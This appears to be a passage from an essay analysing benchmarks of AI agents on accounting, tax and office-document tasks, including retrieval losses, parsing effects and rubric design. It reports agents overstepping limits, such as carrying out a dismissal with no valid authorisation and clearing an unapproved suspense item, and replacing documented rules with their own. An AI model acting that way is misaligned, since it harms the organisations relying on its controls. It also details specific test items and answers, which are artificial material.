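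The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of 16.1%, which understates the benefit of readable text. That figure matches the runs in which agents already had the right pages. When agents had to search the whole collection, the relative gain averaged about 44%, presumably because readable text helps an agent find a page as well as read it.

Databricks also tested its own agent with two parsers that compete with the one it sells. The agent averaged 50.4% with the Databricks parser, 38.4% with the open-source Docling and 31.1% with Unstructured.io. The two competitors' scores alone differ by about 7 points, so anyone reporting a score should name the parser as well as the model.

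The right share of scans in a test depends on the office's paperwork. Blurry pages from the 1940s are of little use for testing a model for an accounts department that receives most of its invoices as digital files, but they are more useful for one that handles photographed receipts and faxed delivery notes. A reasonable approach is to match the mix of scans and digital files in a real month's paperwork and report the score on scans separately.

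### Scores with and without the documents

Without documents, the models in *OfficeQA Pro* answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, and with web search, fewer than 12%. Agents given the full set of PDFs averaged 34.1%, ranging from 18.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The score from memory is low partly because Databricks had removed the questions that two earlier models could answer unaided. The score with documents is also lower because Databricks moved 113 questions that two strong agents had both solved into an easier set. The web result isn't directly comparable either, because the models had to search and answer in a single response, and about 80% of the time Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of space before answering.

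Later scores are higher but hard to compare. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reported 50% for GPT-5.5 in May and described it as the best result so far, but GPT-5.4 had scored 56.4% in March with parsed text. The May record is presumably for PDFs, so a score means little unless the document format is also reported.

Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a successor benchmark with 90 questions on about 120,000 pages, from the archive that Tambi and colleagues later used. Questions require an average of 6.7 source documents, up from about two in the original. Four leading models averaged 37.5% in their makers' harnesses. The best of them reached 60% in Genie, the agent that Databricks sells, and the winning team in a university competition reached 63.3%. Genie works from parsed text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage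 comes from the harness. Parsing did affect the cost. In its standard harness, where it kept trying to convert large numbers of documents, Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $37.36 per attempt, about nine times as much as in Genie.

In the most recent results on TreasuryQA Bench, from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts, Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the weakest of the ten agents, in 16.7%. Opus solved 81.4% of the questions at least once in three attempts, but only 45.7% all three times. The test didn't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

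People find this kind of work hard too. For *OfficeQA Pro*, three people who had helped write the questions tried 30 that they had not worked on. These came from the full set, which includes easier questions. The people got 34.6% right and took 31 minutes per question, while agents working from PDFs got 50.0% right and took 15 minutes. The people often chose a row with a similar label, gave the answer in the wrong units or made typing errors.

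*AGORA* (2026), a test on collections of workplace documents, had the opposite result. Graduate researchers answered 82.5% of 40 questions correctly, and the best model answered 60.0%. The researchers used the same text search as the agents, whereas the people in the Databricks study browsed PDFs on a website, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. None of these people did the work for a living, so the results don't show how an accountant would compare with the models.

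### Misread digits and printed errors

About three-quarters of the failed attempts in TreasuryQA Bench gave a wrong number, and most of the rest gave no number. Misread digits were the most common cause, at 36% of failures. Tambi and colleagues found this mistake in 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% of answers on very blurry ones. They checked answers with a program partly because a model judge had accepted 32 wrong answers, most of them off by a single digit.

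These figures probably exaggerate how often misreading would matter in an office. Each question depends on a number that the page's own totals can confirm, which Tambi and colleagues say favours faint numbers. Even on clear scans, Opus 5.5 solved only 62% of its attempts, compared with 60% on very blurry ones, although the questions in the two groups also differ in other ways.

Misreading was also the agents' main weakness in the much easier browser tasks from Artificial Analysis. Several agents lost no points to wrong clicks or keystrokes.

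An agent can guard against misreading by comparing a figure with the totals, but it then has to act on any discrepancy. In seven of the Treasury questions, the figure printed in the original document is wrong. One question asks how much spending on salaries and expenses at the Census Bureau grew from 1979 to 1980. The 1979 subtotal is printed as $50,521,194.74, but its rows add up to $50,531,194.75. The corrected figure gives growth of 9.11%. The printed one gives 9.13%, which was the answer in eight of 30 attempts.

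Agents succeeded in 24% of attempts on the seven questions and 41% on the others. In 30 failed replies, the agent reported the printed figure even though its own check had pointed to the right answer.

Some of these replies would be acceptable work in an office. An accountant who finds that a published subtotal is wrong would normally give both figures and explain the difference. TreasuryQA Bench's grading program checks only the final number, so it fails an agent that gives the printed figure and points out the error, but passes one that corrects the figure without telling anyone. Test designers who include errors like this should either specify in the prompt which figure to use or give credit for reporting the discrepancy.

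Gemini 4 Argon was right 83% of the time when it gave a number, compared with 69% for Opus, but more than a quarter of its attempts hit the 30-minute limit. A longer limit might not have helped much, because only 7 of Argon's 58 unfinished attempts contained the right answer.

### Measuring how much finding costs

A failed attempt doesn't always reveal which step went wrong. The oracle condition offers a way to estimate it. The author runs the same tasks twice, once with the model searching for itself and once with exactly the documents that contain the answer. If E is the score when the model must search and O is the score in the oracle condition, both in percent, then:

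loss from finding = O − E

remaining loss = 100 − O

An early example is HERB, a simulated software firm with 530 employees and 39,190 messages, documents and other records. Choubey, Peng and colleagues at Salesforce, a business-software company, built it for *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025). To answer a typical question, a model must name the author and reviewers of a product plan, whose names are scattered across chats and meeting transcripts. The table compares two models' results on HERB with the average result of three agents on the Treasury bulletins in *OfficeQA Pro*.

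| Test | E | O | Loss from finding | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated software firm, GPT-4o | 33.0 | 61.7 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
| Simulated software firm, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4 | 85.8 | 60.4 | 14.2 |
| Treasury bulletins as PDFs | 34.1 | 51.6 | 17.5 | 48.4 |
| Treasury bulletins as parsed text | 46.6 | 59.7 | 13.1 | 40.3 |

On E alone, GPT-4o looks like the better model for HERB. But Gemini was far better at using the right records once it had them, and lost most of its points because it didn't find them. A better search tool would probably have helped Gemini more. (HERB's scores average quality ratings with a measure of how many correct names or links the answer contains, so the losses are in points of score and not shares of questions.)

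Choubey and colleagues also tested intermediate conditions, which show how much each step contributed to Gemini's 60-point loss. Its score rose from 25.4 to 41.9 when it had to search only the right product's records, to 76.6 when it received all of those records at once instead of searching, and to 85.8 when the irrelevant records were removed. GPT-4o, however, scored lower when given all of a product's records (38.8) than when it searched them (43.4).

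On the Treasury bulletins, having to find the right pages lowers the newer models' scores much less than the errors they still make when given those pages. The tests differ too much for this to show that search has improved since 2025. When the models have the right pages in clean text, most of their remaining errors come from rounding too early or using the wrong formula, according to Databricks.

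O − E includes the effect of trouble reading documents as well as trouble finding them. An agent with the whole collection of PDFs has to convert many pages to find out what they contain, while an agent in the oracle condition converts only a few. With parsed text instead of PDFs, GPT-5.4's O − E fell from 18.8 points to 9.0, so much of its apparent search problem was trouble reading. For Claude Opus 4.6, O − E was 12.8 points in both formats.

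The chosen pages also hint at which figure to use. The Treasury often revised its figures in later bulletins, and agents tended to stop at the first plausible value even though their instructions asked for the latest revision. In the oracle condition, they don't see the outdated page. O therefore includes help with deciding which document governs, which an accountant would consider part of the judgement rather than the search.

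Even when models are given all the evidence, some of their errors come from failing to find things in it. Choubey and colleagues examined 50 questions that Gemini got wrong despite having all the evidence. It reasoned incorrectly on 32, overlooked some of the evidence on 16 and didn't answer two. When asked which customer had the most active bugs, for instance, models counted only reopened bugs and missed those that nobody had fixed.

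Adding help one step at a time gives a finer breakdown. For the unemployment trust fund, this would mean attaching the 1945 volume, then only page 668, then a correct transcription of the table. Attaching the volume would probably change little, since 16 of the 19 failed attempts found the right cell but misread it. The transcription should fix nearly all of those 16.

HERB includes 699 questions that its files don't answer, and the oracle condition can't be used for these because there is nothing to attach. When models had to search for the files themselves, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 64% of these questions as unanswerable and OpenAI's o4-mini recognised 6%. A clerk who can't find an invoice eventually has to decide that the company never received it, and a test in which every document exists doesn't test that decision.

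### When a task needs several files

Many accounting tasks fail if a single document is missing. If a task needs n files and the model finds each with probability p, independently of the others, it finds all of them with probability pⁿ. With seven files (roughly the average in APEX-Accounting) and a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

| Files needed | All found, at 95% each | All found, at 99% each |
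|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 7 | 70% | 93% |
| 24 | 29% | 79% |

Questions in the original *OfficeQA Pro* use about two documents on average, and those in its second version use up to 24. If a task requires seven files, a model needs a 98.5% chance of finding each one to find them all nine times out of ten. A small improvement in search can therefore greatly increase the number of tasks a model finishes, and adding more files makes a test harder even if each file is easy to find.

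The calculation assumes that finding one file has no effect on the chance of finding another, which is often untrue. If a task needs the bank statements for seven months and they are all in one folder with similar names, a model that finds one will usually find the rest. The chance of finding all seven is then close to 95%. If the model instead never misses more than one file per attempt, the chance is 100% − 7 × 5%, or 65%. The true figure is between 65% and 95%, so the formula's 70% is near the low end.

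Results from TreasuryQA Bench fit this. Opus 5.5 solved 75% of its attempts on questions that draw on two to five documents, but only 61% on those that need just one. The questions with several documents often compare one year with another, and an agent that has found one year's volume knows what the next is called. (They also differ in other ways, such as how legible the scans are.)

Files also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose a model finds six of the seven files 99% of the time and the last, an amendment in somebody's email folder, half the time. Its chance of finding all seven is 0.99⁶ × 0.5, or 47%. Using the average rate of 92% in the formula would give 56%. The author should estimate the chance for each file separately and give the most attention to the obscure one. If only one document mentions the amendment, a model that misses that document will almost certainly miss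 the amendment too.

Repeated attempts by the same model aren't independent either. If they were, a model with a 70% chance of finding everything on each attempt would do so at least once in three attempts in 97% of cases. But a model that overlooks a folder once will probably overlook it again. Tambi and colleagues found that agents mostly solved a question in all three attempts or in none, and in 72 cases an agent gave the same wrong number three times.

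Different models make the same mistakes too. For about 62% of the wrong numbers, at least one other agent gave the same number, and on 20 of the 70 questions the most common answer was wrong. A majority vote among the ten agents would therefore solve at most 50 questions, although 68 were solved at least once. A company that runs two models and accepts any figure they agree on would have less protection against errors than it might expect.

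### The law firm's $23,500

Finding the right file can depend on knowing that the file matters, as a task in APEX-Accounting shows. The task uses the books of an invented law firm that sometimes pays costs for its clients. A cost is an asset for the firm, called a client cost advance, if the client will repay it, and an expense otherwise. The model is prompted to reconcile the firm's list of advances with its accounts and to check whether the firm classified the costs correctly.

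The firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers on one case, Whitfield, as an expense, but an authorisation in an addendum on cost recovery made them an advance. In one attempt described by Benchek and colleagues, the model Muse-Spark-1.1 made 41 tool calls. It read the list of advances, searched the accounts for the Whitfield case and found the lawyers' bills, but never opened the addendum.

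The model then reported that the list of advances and the account agreed because both showed zero. It proposed relabelling three other items worth $2,950 and concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment in dollars. It met 11 of the 24 grading criteria.

Matching zeros are weak evidence here, because both records would still show zero if the firm had wrongly treated every advance as an expense. Reconciling the records can reveal a cost missing from only one of them, but not one missing from both.

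Benchek and colleagues classify the attempt mainly as a failure to gather information, which then led to a reasoning failure. They have good reason to, because the model was able to consider this kind of error: it later checked whether the firm had wrongly expensed costs on two other cases. For the Whitfield bills, it lacked the document that showed they were wrong.

But the reasoning failure may have come first. To answer the prompt's direct question about whether the firm had classified its costs correctly, the model needed to know which costs the client had to repay. A careful accountant would have looked for the terms of the agreement as soon as the lawyers' bills turned up. A better search tool might not have helped, because the model was already in the right files and ready to search further. It seems to have missed the addendum because it treated the question as settled.

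Benchek and colleagues attribute most failures of the best models to reasoning and relatively few to gathering information. Someone who labeled every unopened file as a search problem, or every unasked question as a reasoning problem, could get a different split from the same attempts.

More runs could help show why the model failed this task. The author could first attach the addendum along with several other client agreements, so that its presence isn't an obvious hint. If the model then treats the $23,500 as an advance, the obstacle was getting the document, though the attachments may also have reminded it to check the terms. If it doesn't, the author could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the addendum determines which costs the client repays. If the model succeeds only with this sentence, it can apply the rule but didn't recognise which document contained it, whereas if it still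 fails, it has a problem with the accounting.

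## Testing judgement and unwritten knowledge

In the Whitfield case, a careful accountant would have looked for the client's agreement without being told to. People tend to call this tacit judgement, but the phrase covers four different things, and a test needs a different method to include each one.

### Four things that people call tacit judgement

| What the worker brings | Example from the late legal bill | How a test can include it |
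|---|---|---|
| Professional rules | Work done in March is a March expense | Leave the rule out of the prompt |
| Company habits | Legal fees go to the department that hired the lawyers | Supply the books for earlier months |
| Facts that only people know | The $3,000 discount agreed by telephone | Simulate a colleague who can answer questions |
| Noticing problems | The law firm's new bank details | Put the evidence in the files and don't mention it |

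Professional rules are the easiest to include, because the model can learn them from textbooks and published standards, but models still often fail to apply them. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, attributes 28% of failures to a lack of professional judgement, meaning that the agent didn't follow standard practice an expert would apply by default. Misreading or poor judgement explained 85% of failed attempts among Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52% among agents from four other developers. The Claude and GPT agents made far fewer errors than the others in building the spreadsheet, but no fewer errors of judgement.

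A model can infer a company's habits only if the test includes records of them. Suppose the January and February ledgers charge legal fees to whichever department hired the lawyers. A model that opens those ledgers can do the same in March, whereas one that relies on general knowledge will probably choose a central legal account. The test designer should supply enough months to show a pattern, and can then run the same tasks without the earlier files. If the score doesn't change, the model either ignored the files or could guess the habit without them.

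A repeated mistake in past records can look like established practice. If a clerk has expensed the whole annual insurance premium every January, but company policy is to spread it over the year, a model that copies last year's entry repeats the error. A test writer who includes such a conflict must make sure the files contain evidence of which record is right.

When only people know a fact, somebody has to ask them for it, as with the telephone discount. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a human resources employee who has to determine staff members' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are scattered among a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources conflict, and some of the information is confidential.

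Few tests include anything like this. Barres and colleagues had a language model read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks, and only 23% claimed to include any of six organisational conditions, such as scattered information or limits on who may decide. Work with colleagues was nearly absent. The share is rising, from 1 of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 33% of those published in 2026. (Two of the paper's four authors work for Mercor, which would benefit from demand for such tests.)

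A test of whether a model notices problems has to give credit for something the prompt didn't request, which APEX-Accounting's rubrics don't do. As with tasks that reward asking questions, the test also needs matching files in which nothing is wrong. Giving the model a client's incomplete request is another way to test this. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on production work, found that agents doing purchasing tasks optimised the objectives in the request but violated its unstated constraints.

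### What a rubric can state

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge in 1966 by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge within organisations, quotes him and gives workplace examples of such knowledge, including team conventions and awareness of past failures.

By Polanyi's standard, the telephone discount isn't tacit, because the in-house lawyer could state it in one sentence. Barres and colleagues likewise distinguish scattered information from knowledge that people can pick up only from examples or practice. An author who wants to simulate a colleague such as the lawyer can use a language model and write the discount into its instructions. The author can't write down knowledge that nobody can put into words, but can include the past decisions from which a newcomer would learn it.

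If a rubric includes the criterion that the $23,500 in lawyers' fees should be treated as an asset, somebody has already put that judgement into words, so the test may no longer be measuring tacit knowledge.

The doubt is only partly justified. The criterion gives the verdict on a single case, and the model doesn't see it. An accountant can often explain a decision afterwards without being able to list in advance everything that would have changed it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) traces a similar idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a rule doesn't contain its own meaning and that a community's interpretation determines what counts as following it. On this view, a rubric records how accountants would apply their rules to one set of facts, and the model still has to work out for itself how to apply them.

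However, the score leaves out anything the experts can't turn into a criterion. In the human resources tasks in *AlphaEval*, agents scored two to three times higher where the criteria were quantifiable than where the task required holistic judgement. A test that uses only criteria that are easy to state may therefore overestimate how well a model does the whole job.

*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) proposes that when an organisation writes down how it decides, it should also record the questions it has not yet settled, so that somebody must answer them before the next case. A test designer could similarly note which fact would reverse the verdict, then build a second task in which that fact is different. A model that gets both tasks right has probably understood the reason for the verdict rather than guessed the usual answer.

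### The $15,000 donation

Benchek and colleagues examined 74 failed attempts at APEX-Accounting by the three best models. They listed the types of failure with accounting experts, and a language model then assigned one type to each attempt.

| Type of failure | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | 21 | 13 |
| Gathering information | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Following instructions | 1 | 4 | 3 |
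| Planning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Using tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 28 | 22 |

Reasoning failures made up 79% of the total for Fable, 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Muse Spark. These percentages are rough because there were so few attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 91% for Fable and from about 39% to 77% for Muse Spark, so the difference between the two may be due to chance. The attempts also came only from low-scoring runs, and attempts that narrowly missed a full score could have failed for other reasons. Benchek and colleagues compared the grading model with human experts, but they report no such check for the labels. Giving each attempt a single label also hides mixed cases such as the Whitfield one.

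The broad category of "reasoning" failures covers any case in which the model had the right information but applied faulty logic or calculation to it. Of the 53 reasoning failures, 22 involved faulty inference from non-numeric information, which is the closest to what an accountant would call judgement. Another 16 were mistakes in filtering or combining data, and in seven the model dropped or contradicted its own correct result. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol should have divided by a fixed total of hotel room-nights but subtracted the out-of-order rooms from it.

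The clearest failure of judgement concerns a restricted donation, which is money given on conditions. The organisation records this money separately and "releases" it, or reclassifies it as free to spend, once the restriction no longer applies. Claude Fable 5 released a restricted balance of $15,000 because it treated a report by the programme director as the donor's written authorisation. The entry doesn't change the organisation's total funds, but it overstates the amount the organisation can spend freely by $15,000.

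The director can't give permission on the donor's behalf, but the mistake is understandable. A programme director probably knows more than anyone about how the programme uses its money, and if a restriction ends when the organisation has spent the money as intended, the director's report could be good evidence that it has. Barres and colleagues use a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control that comes partly from knowing the most. The director may have had a good deal of real authority over the programme but no formal authority to lift the restriction.

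A test can check this kind of judgement by including a document that looks decisive but comes from the wrong person. To find out whether the model considers who wrote it, the test writer could replace the director's report with a letter from the donor and change nothing else. The model should keep the money restricted in the original version and release it in the version with the donor's letter.

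Models can still miss approvals and other controls when the files say outright who may approve what. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), a study from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tested this with 65 tasks. Each task comes with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and the prompt tells the agent to do some routine work according to it. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in only 36.2% of its attempts. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the scores of the leading models tested in June, so they usually got most of the job right, but the criterion they missed was often an approval or some other control.

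In one finance task, the handbook requires a manager's approval for any suspense item above $5,000. A suspense item is an amount held in a temporary account until someone works out where it belongs. The junior analyst responsible for a $7,500 item had approved it himself. Claude Opus 4.8 suspected a problem and looked up five user profiles to find out who had posted the approval, but it mistook the analyst for the company's financial controller and cleared the item.

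In a human resources task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who was not among them ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt the team examined. In one attempt, it searched for an authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway.

The handbook contained the rule and the agents had consulted it, so unwritten knowledge cannot explain either failure. The donation error may therefore stem more from a general tendency to accept a plausible document from the wrong person than from not knowing a tacit rule about donors. Writing down more of a company's rules would not necessarily correct that tendency.

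### The condo sale and DAYJOB: Tax

Surge AI added a tax edition to its *DAYJOB* (2026) benchmark family in October. DAYJOB: Tax has 50 environments, each with a client's request and supporting records. The median environment has 30 files and the largest has 123, for a total of 1,789. Most of the files are PDFs, but there are also spreadsheets, emails and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. The agent has to produce a tax return, a workpaper, a review or advice.

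In one assignment, a client called Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly concluded that a sale on either date would meet this requirement.

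But it didn't tell her when she would stop qualifying. If she sells at the end of August 2027, the five-year period starts at the end of August 2022, and she lived in the condo for the first two of those years. If she sells any later, the period includes less than two years of her time there. A sale planned for January could easily be delayed by seven months, and she could lose the exclusion as a result.

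OpenAI's Astra's answers never included the deadline in five attempts, while those from Claude Opus 5.5 included it every time. Finding the deadline takes only the rule the agent had already applied and simple arithmetic, so a lack of tax knowledge probably doesn't explain Astra's omission. Its answers addressed the question as the client had put it, whereas a tax adviser would also have considered what could go wrong with her plan.

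In other assignments in the set, the problem appears only in the records. An industrial company believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, where it may also owe tax. An agent that accepts the client's description has no reason to open the log.

Opus made the opposite mistake with a separating couple who wanted to divide their retirement accounts. It told them they weren't legally married and advised them to keep the accounts separate, which Surge AI describes as a plan built on an unverified assumption. A model can therefore be good at raising issues the client hasn't thought of and still fail to check a fact its whole answer depends on.

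Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest score, passing 10.8% of its attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If every model made five attempts at each assignment, as in the condo example, these scores correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250. The differences are too small to show which model is best.

An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria in the assignment's rubric. With 20 equally weighted criteria, an agent can miss one and still pass, but with 19 it can't miss any. Leaving out the same deadline could therefore fail an assignment with a short rubric but not one with a long rubric. The criteria also cover calculations and supporting evidence, so the 10.8% doesn't measure judgement alone. To measure that, an author should report separately how often the agent met the criteria about issues the client didn't raise.

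### Answers that no document states

Zheng, Wu and Liu (2026), in *ENTLORE*, tested whether models can work out facts about a company that its documents imply but never state. They translated a real company's records from Chinese and anonymised them to build a collection of 2,341 documents, with 907 questions at three levels.

The answer to a level 1 question is in a single document. At level 2, the model has to combine facts from several documents, each of which states its part outright. At level 3, no document states the relationship the question asks about. For example, one report mentions that an engineer worked on a software module, and other documents show that the module belongs to a project. By the company's convention, the engineer counts as having worked on the project, but this isn't written anywhere.

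An accounts clerk often has to make similar connections. An invoice might mention only "the Leeds job", while the ledger lists projects by number. The clerk charges it to project 4417 because the same people and dates appear in both, although no document links the Leeds job to that number.

Zheng and colleagues ran the test with various search methods and also in an oracle condition, for which they prepared the evidence in four forms:

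- the relevant paragraphs alone
- the full documents, all at once
- a list of the right documents, which the agent opens and reads page by page
- the same documents inside an automatically compiled wiki

Comparing these forms can show whether a model has trouble finding the right paragraph in a document or moving between documents. None of the forms supplies the unstated relationship. The main results use the list of documents, and the table gives the average percentage of correct answers for eight models.

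| Where the answer is | Best search method | Given the right documents | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one document (level 1) | 63.2 | 87.4 | 12.6 |
| Spread over several documents (level 2) | 52.5 | 93.8 | 6.2 |
| Implied but not stated (level 3) | 36.2 | 69.6 | 30.4 |

Having the right documents nearly doubled the score at level 3, but the models still lost 30.4 points, about five times as many as at level 2. Combining several documents doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since the models did that very well when the documents stated each fact.

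Part of the remaining loss comes from the prompt, which told the models to use only what they had read and not to assert facts absent from the pages. At level 3, the pages never contain the answer. In about a fifth of the level 3 answers that scored zero, the model reported that the documents didn't contain the fact, compared with 3% to 4% at the other levels. On eight questions that asked how many people worked on a project, models would list the right people but decline to give the total because no document stated it. Zheng and colleagues attribute roughly a fifth of the loss to this instruction. Subtracting that fifth leaves a loss of about 24 points, still far more than at level 2.

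Not all of those 24 points reflect poor reasoning, because the models never saw the company's conventions. A new employee might not know whether a week's help with a module counts as work on the project. Zheng and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and accept one of their conventions only after listing its exceptions, which include meetings, reviews and support for other teams. A model that declines to credit the engineer may be reasoning sensibly from the information it has.

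Testers could also state the relevant convention plainly in a further run, like the extra sentence about the addendum in the Whitfield example. If the level 3 score then rose from 70% to 90%, missing knowledge would have caused two-thirds of the loss.

### Would better context close the gap?

In APEX-Accounting, the three best models usually had the right documents and then misused them. This seems to contradict the argument, made by many people who sell or install AI systems for offices, that the models are already good enough and mainly lack information about the company. Benchek and colleagues also compared a standard harness with one modelled on Ramp's, and the average score was only 1.2 percentage points higher with the second. The second harness organised the model's work differently but added no facts about the company, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of context.

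The failure analysis has a similar limitation. The team designed every task so that an expert could solve it from the files alone, and it removed the tasks in which the model should have asked a question, so a model couldn't fail because it lacked a fact that nobody had written down. The list of failure types includes failing to ask for clarification, but unsurprisingly the model that labelled the attempts never used it. The analysis shows that models make many mistakes with complete files, but not how often incomplete files would cause mistakes in a real accounts department.

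Other tests give better evidence that context matters. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on simplified, well-defined versions of APEX-Accounting tasks. These versions may also need less reasoning, so the result doesn't separate the effect of context from that of easier reasoning. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, made a cleaner comparison in its test of tax-filing agents, where access to IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Those documents contain public rules, some of which the model must already have known, so the gain from supplying a company's private practices could be larger.

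*PRAXIS* (2026) describes a case in which a coding agent had no access to a fact it needed. The agent had to follow a convention between two parts of a program, but the convention appeared neither in the request nor in the code it could read. It confidently submitted well-formed work that failed every test. Nothing in the files suggested that anything was missing, so the agent had no reason to search further or ask. A model that books $14,200 for the legal bill because it doesn't know about the telephone discount is in the same position.

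In other studies, agents had the evidence but handled it badly. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 failed attempts by twelve models to meet a project's true requirements. In 72, the agent mishandled evidence about those requirements. Most often, in 25 cases, it replaced a documented rule with one of its own and defended it through several submissions. In another 10, it acted on the project owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. In *AGORA*, the test on workplace documents, agents failed mostly because they skipped a necessary document, took the wrong value from the right one or ignored a requirement. This partly conflicts with Benchek and colleagues' finding that the best models reliably locate what they need, perhaps because *AGORA* also counted the failures of much weaker models.

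The evidence suggests that context alone would not close the gap. Models lose many points on tests whose files are complete, and in the handbook tests they broke written rules that they had found. But these tests can't show that context is unimportant, because they supplied it. An accounts department would probably see failures like these as well as failures caused by missing facts. The latter would probably be harder to spot, because the work would agree with every document on file.

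Missing facts may also come to account for a larger share of the remaining failures if models keep getting better at using the information they have. In the handbook tests, the best score rose from 21.9% in June to 36.2% in July with the release of one new model.

### When experts disagree

Accountants don't always agree on the right treatment, which is a serious objection to any test that accepts only one answer. Suppose a company pays $8,000 for a new engine for an old delivery van. One accountant might treat it as a repair and expense it at once. Another might argue that the engine extends the van's life, record it as an asset and spread the cost over several years. If the answer key contains only the first treatment, a model that chooses the second loses points for a defensible decision.

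Benchek and colleagues looked for such cases by having independent experts solve 20 of their tasks with only the prompt and the files. The experts' answers matched the official ones on 19 tasks. On the other task, they differed on 3 of its 19 criteria, and the team sent it back for revision. The team concludes that the 19 matching tasks each have a single defensible answer.

This is a good check, and few papers describe one this demanding. But a rate of one in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%, or 40 of the benchmark's 160 tasks. One expert's agreement also doesn't prove that a second would agree. The risk of flawed tasks is greater because the team had kept the sets of tasks on which models scored lowest. A model can't score well against a wrong or arbitrary answer key, so selecting for difficulty tends to retain flawed tasks too. The team sensibly ran its check after this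 selection.

It also reports that three experts were unanimous on 89.2% of grading decisions. The experts were judging whether a model's answer met an existing criterion, not whether the criterion itself was right. They could all agree that a model had recorded the engine as an asset while disagreeing about whether it should have.

Authors can also ensure that a task has only one right answer by putting more information in the files. If the files say that the van owner's policy is to expense all engine replacements, the answer is no longer in dispute, but the task now tests whether the model finds and follows the policy. Panavas and colleagues do this with their handbooks, and in one task the prompt specifies whose word to follow if an email contradicts the handbook. Zheng and colleagues accept a question only if it has one answer under the conventions of the company in their documents, even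 if another company's conventions would give a different answer.

A policy can't settle everything, and the tasks on which experts differ may need the most judgement. Removing them all would leave a test of the easier decisions. For the van, the author could accept either treatment as long as the model gives a reason and applies its choice consistently in later entries. For estimates, several accountants could work out the answer separately before anyone writes the key. If five of them estimate that customers will leave $40,000 to $55,000 unpaid, an answer of $48,000 should pass and one of $5,000 should not.

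## Building a company and its records for the test

A test can require one answer only if the company's records lead to that answer. Suppose the law firm's late invoice shows $14,200 of March work, but the firm's monthly statement, which somebody wrote for the test a week later, shows $14,700. Two accountants could book different amounts, each supported by a document. For APEX-Accounting, Benchek and colleagues had to keep the records of ten invented companies free of accidental contradictions like this while planting deliberate ones.

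### From a company profile to a style guide

Forty-two accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience created the test, and an average of 14 worked on each world. The team began with a short profile of every company, planning the profiles together so they could vary revenue, headcount, industry and location across the set. Each company has its own legal form, way of earning revenue, balances from earlier periods and chart of accounts (the list of accounts in its ledger). All follow US accrual accounting, and the team froze each one at a particular month-end.

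Next, the team wrote a detailed specification of every file in the world and every task. For the legal bill, it would list the invoice, the March ledger, both versions of the accrual policy and the entry the model should make. Planning the files together matters because the same figure usually appears in several of them. The $18,400 total, for example, belongs on the invoice, in the list of unpaid bills and in the April ledger. A world with 73 files has 2,628 pairs, and the files in any pair could accidentally contradict each other.

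The team then reworked a single reference document until its formatting looked realistic, derived a style guide from it, and checked all the company's files against the guide and the specification. Most files contain synthetic data, which experts specified and reviewed. Consistent style makes the company believable and also prevents models from using formatting to find the planted errors. If the only memos with a different date format contained the errors, a model could find them without knowing any accounting. Suppliers' invoices should still look different from the company's own documents.

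The finished test has 10 worlds with 16 tasks each. The tasks in a world require about 73 different files on average, including 38 spreadsheets and 28 PDFs, and a single task requires about 7.5. One large world, with 166 files and 14.1 per task, raises these averages. Without it, they would be 63 and 6.8.

About half the tasks also come with their own files, which appear on the drive when the task begins. This lets an author add a bank statement for one task without changing the answers to the other 15.

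Finding seven or eight files among 73 is much easier than finding them on a shared drive with thousands. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticises earlier simulated companies for containing only the systems and data that their tasks need, without a history of operations or different views for different employees. APEX-Accounting's companies have earlier balances, but the criticism may still partly apply to them. If nearly every file serves some task, a model can guess that an odd addendum matters.

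An author can fix this by adding old invoices, records of finished projects and other ordinary files that no task uses. Such files can lower the score substantially, as the irrelevant records in HERB did for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Keeping a register of traps

The specification for each APEX-Accounting world includes a trap register, which lists every contradiction the team planted. It also states which traps each task should catch. A register for the company with the late legal bill might look like this:

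| Trap | What settles it | Tasks it affects |
|---|---|---|
| An old accrual policy with a $20,000 threshold | The later date on the current policy | Every accrual between $5,000 and $20,000 |
| New bank details on the law firm's invoice | The February invoice and a call to the firm | The next payment run, but not the accrual |
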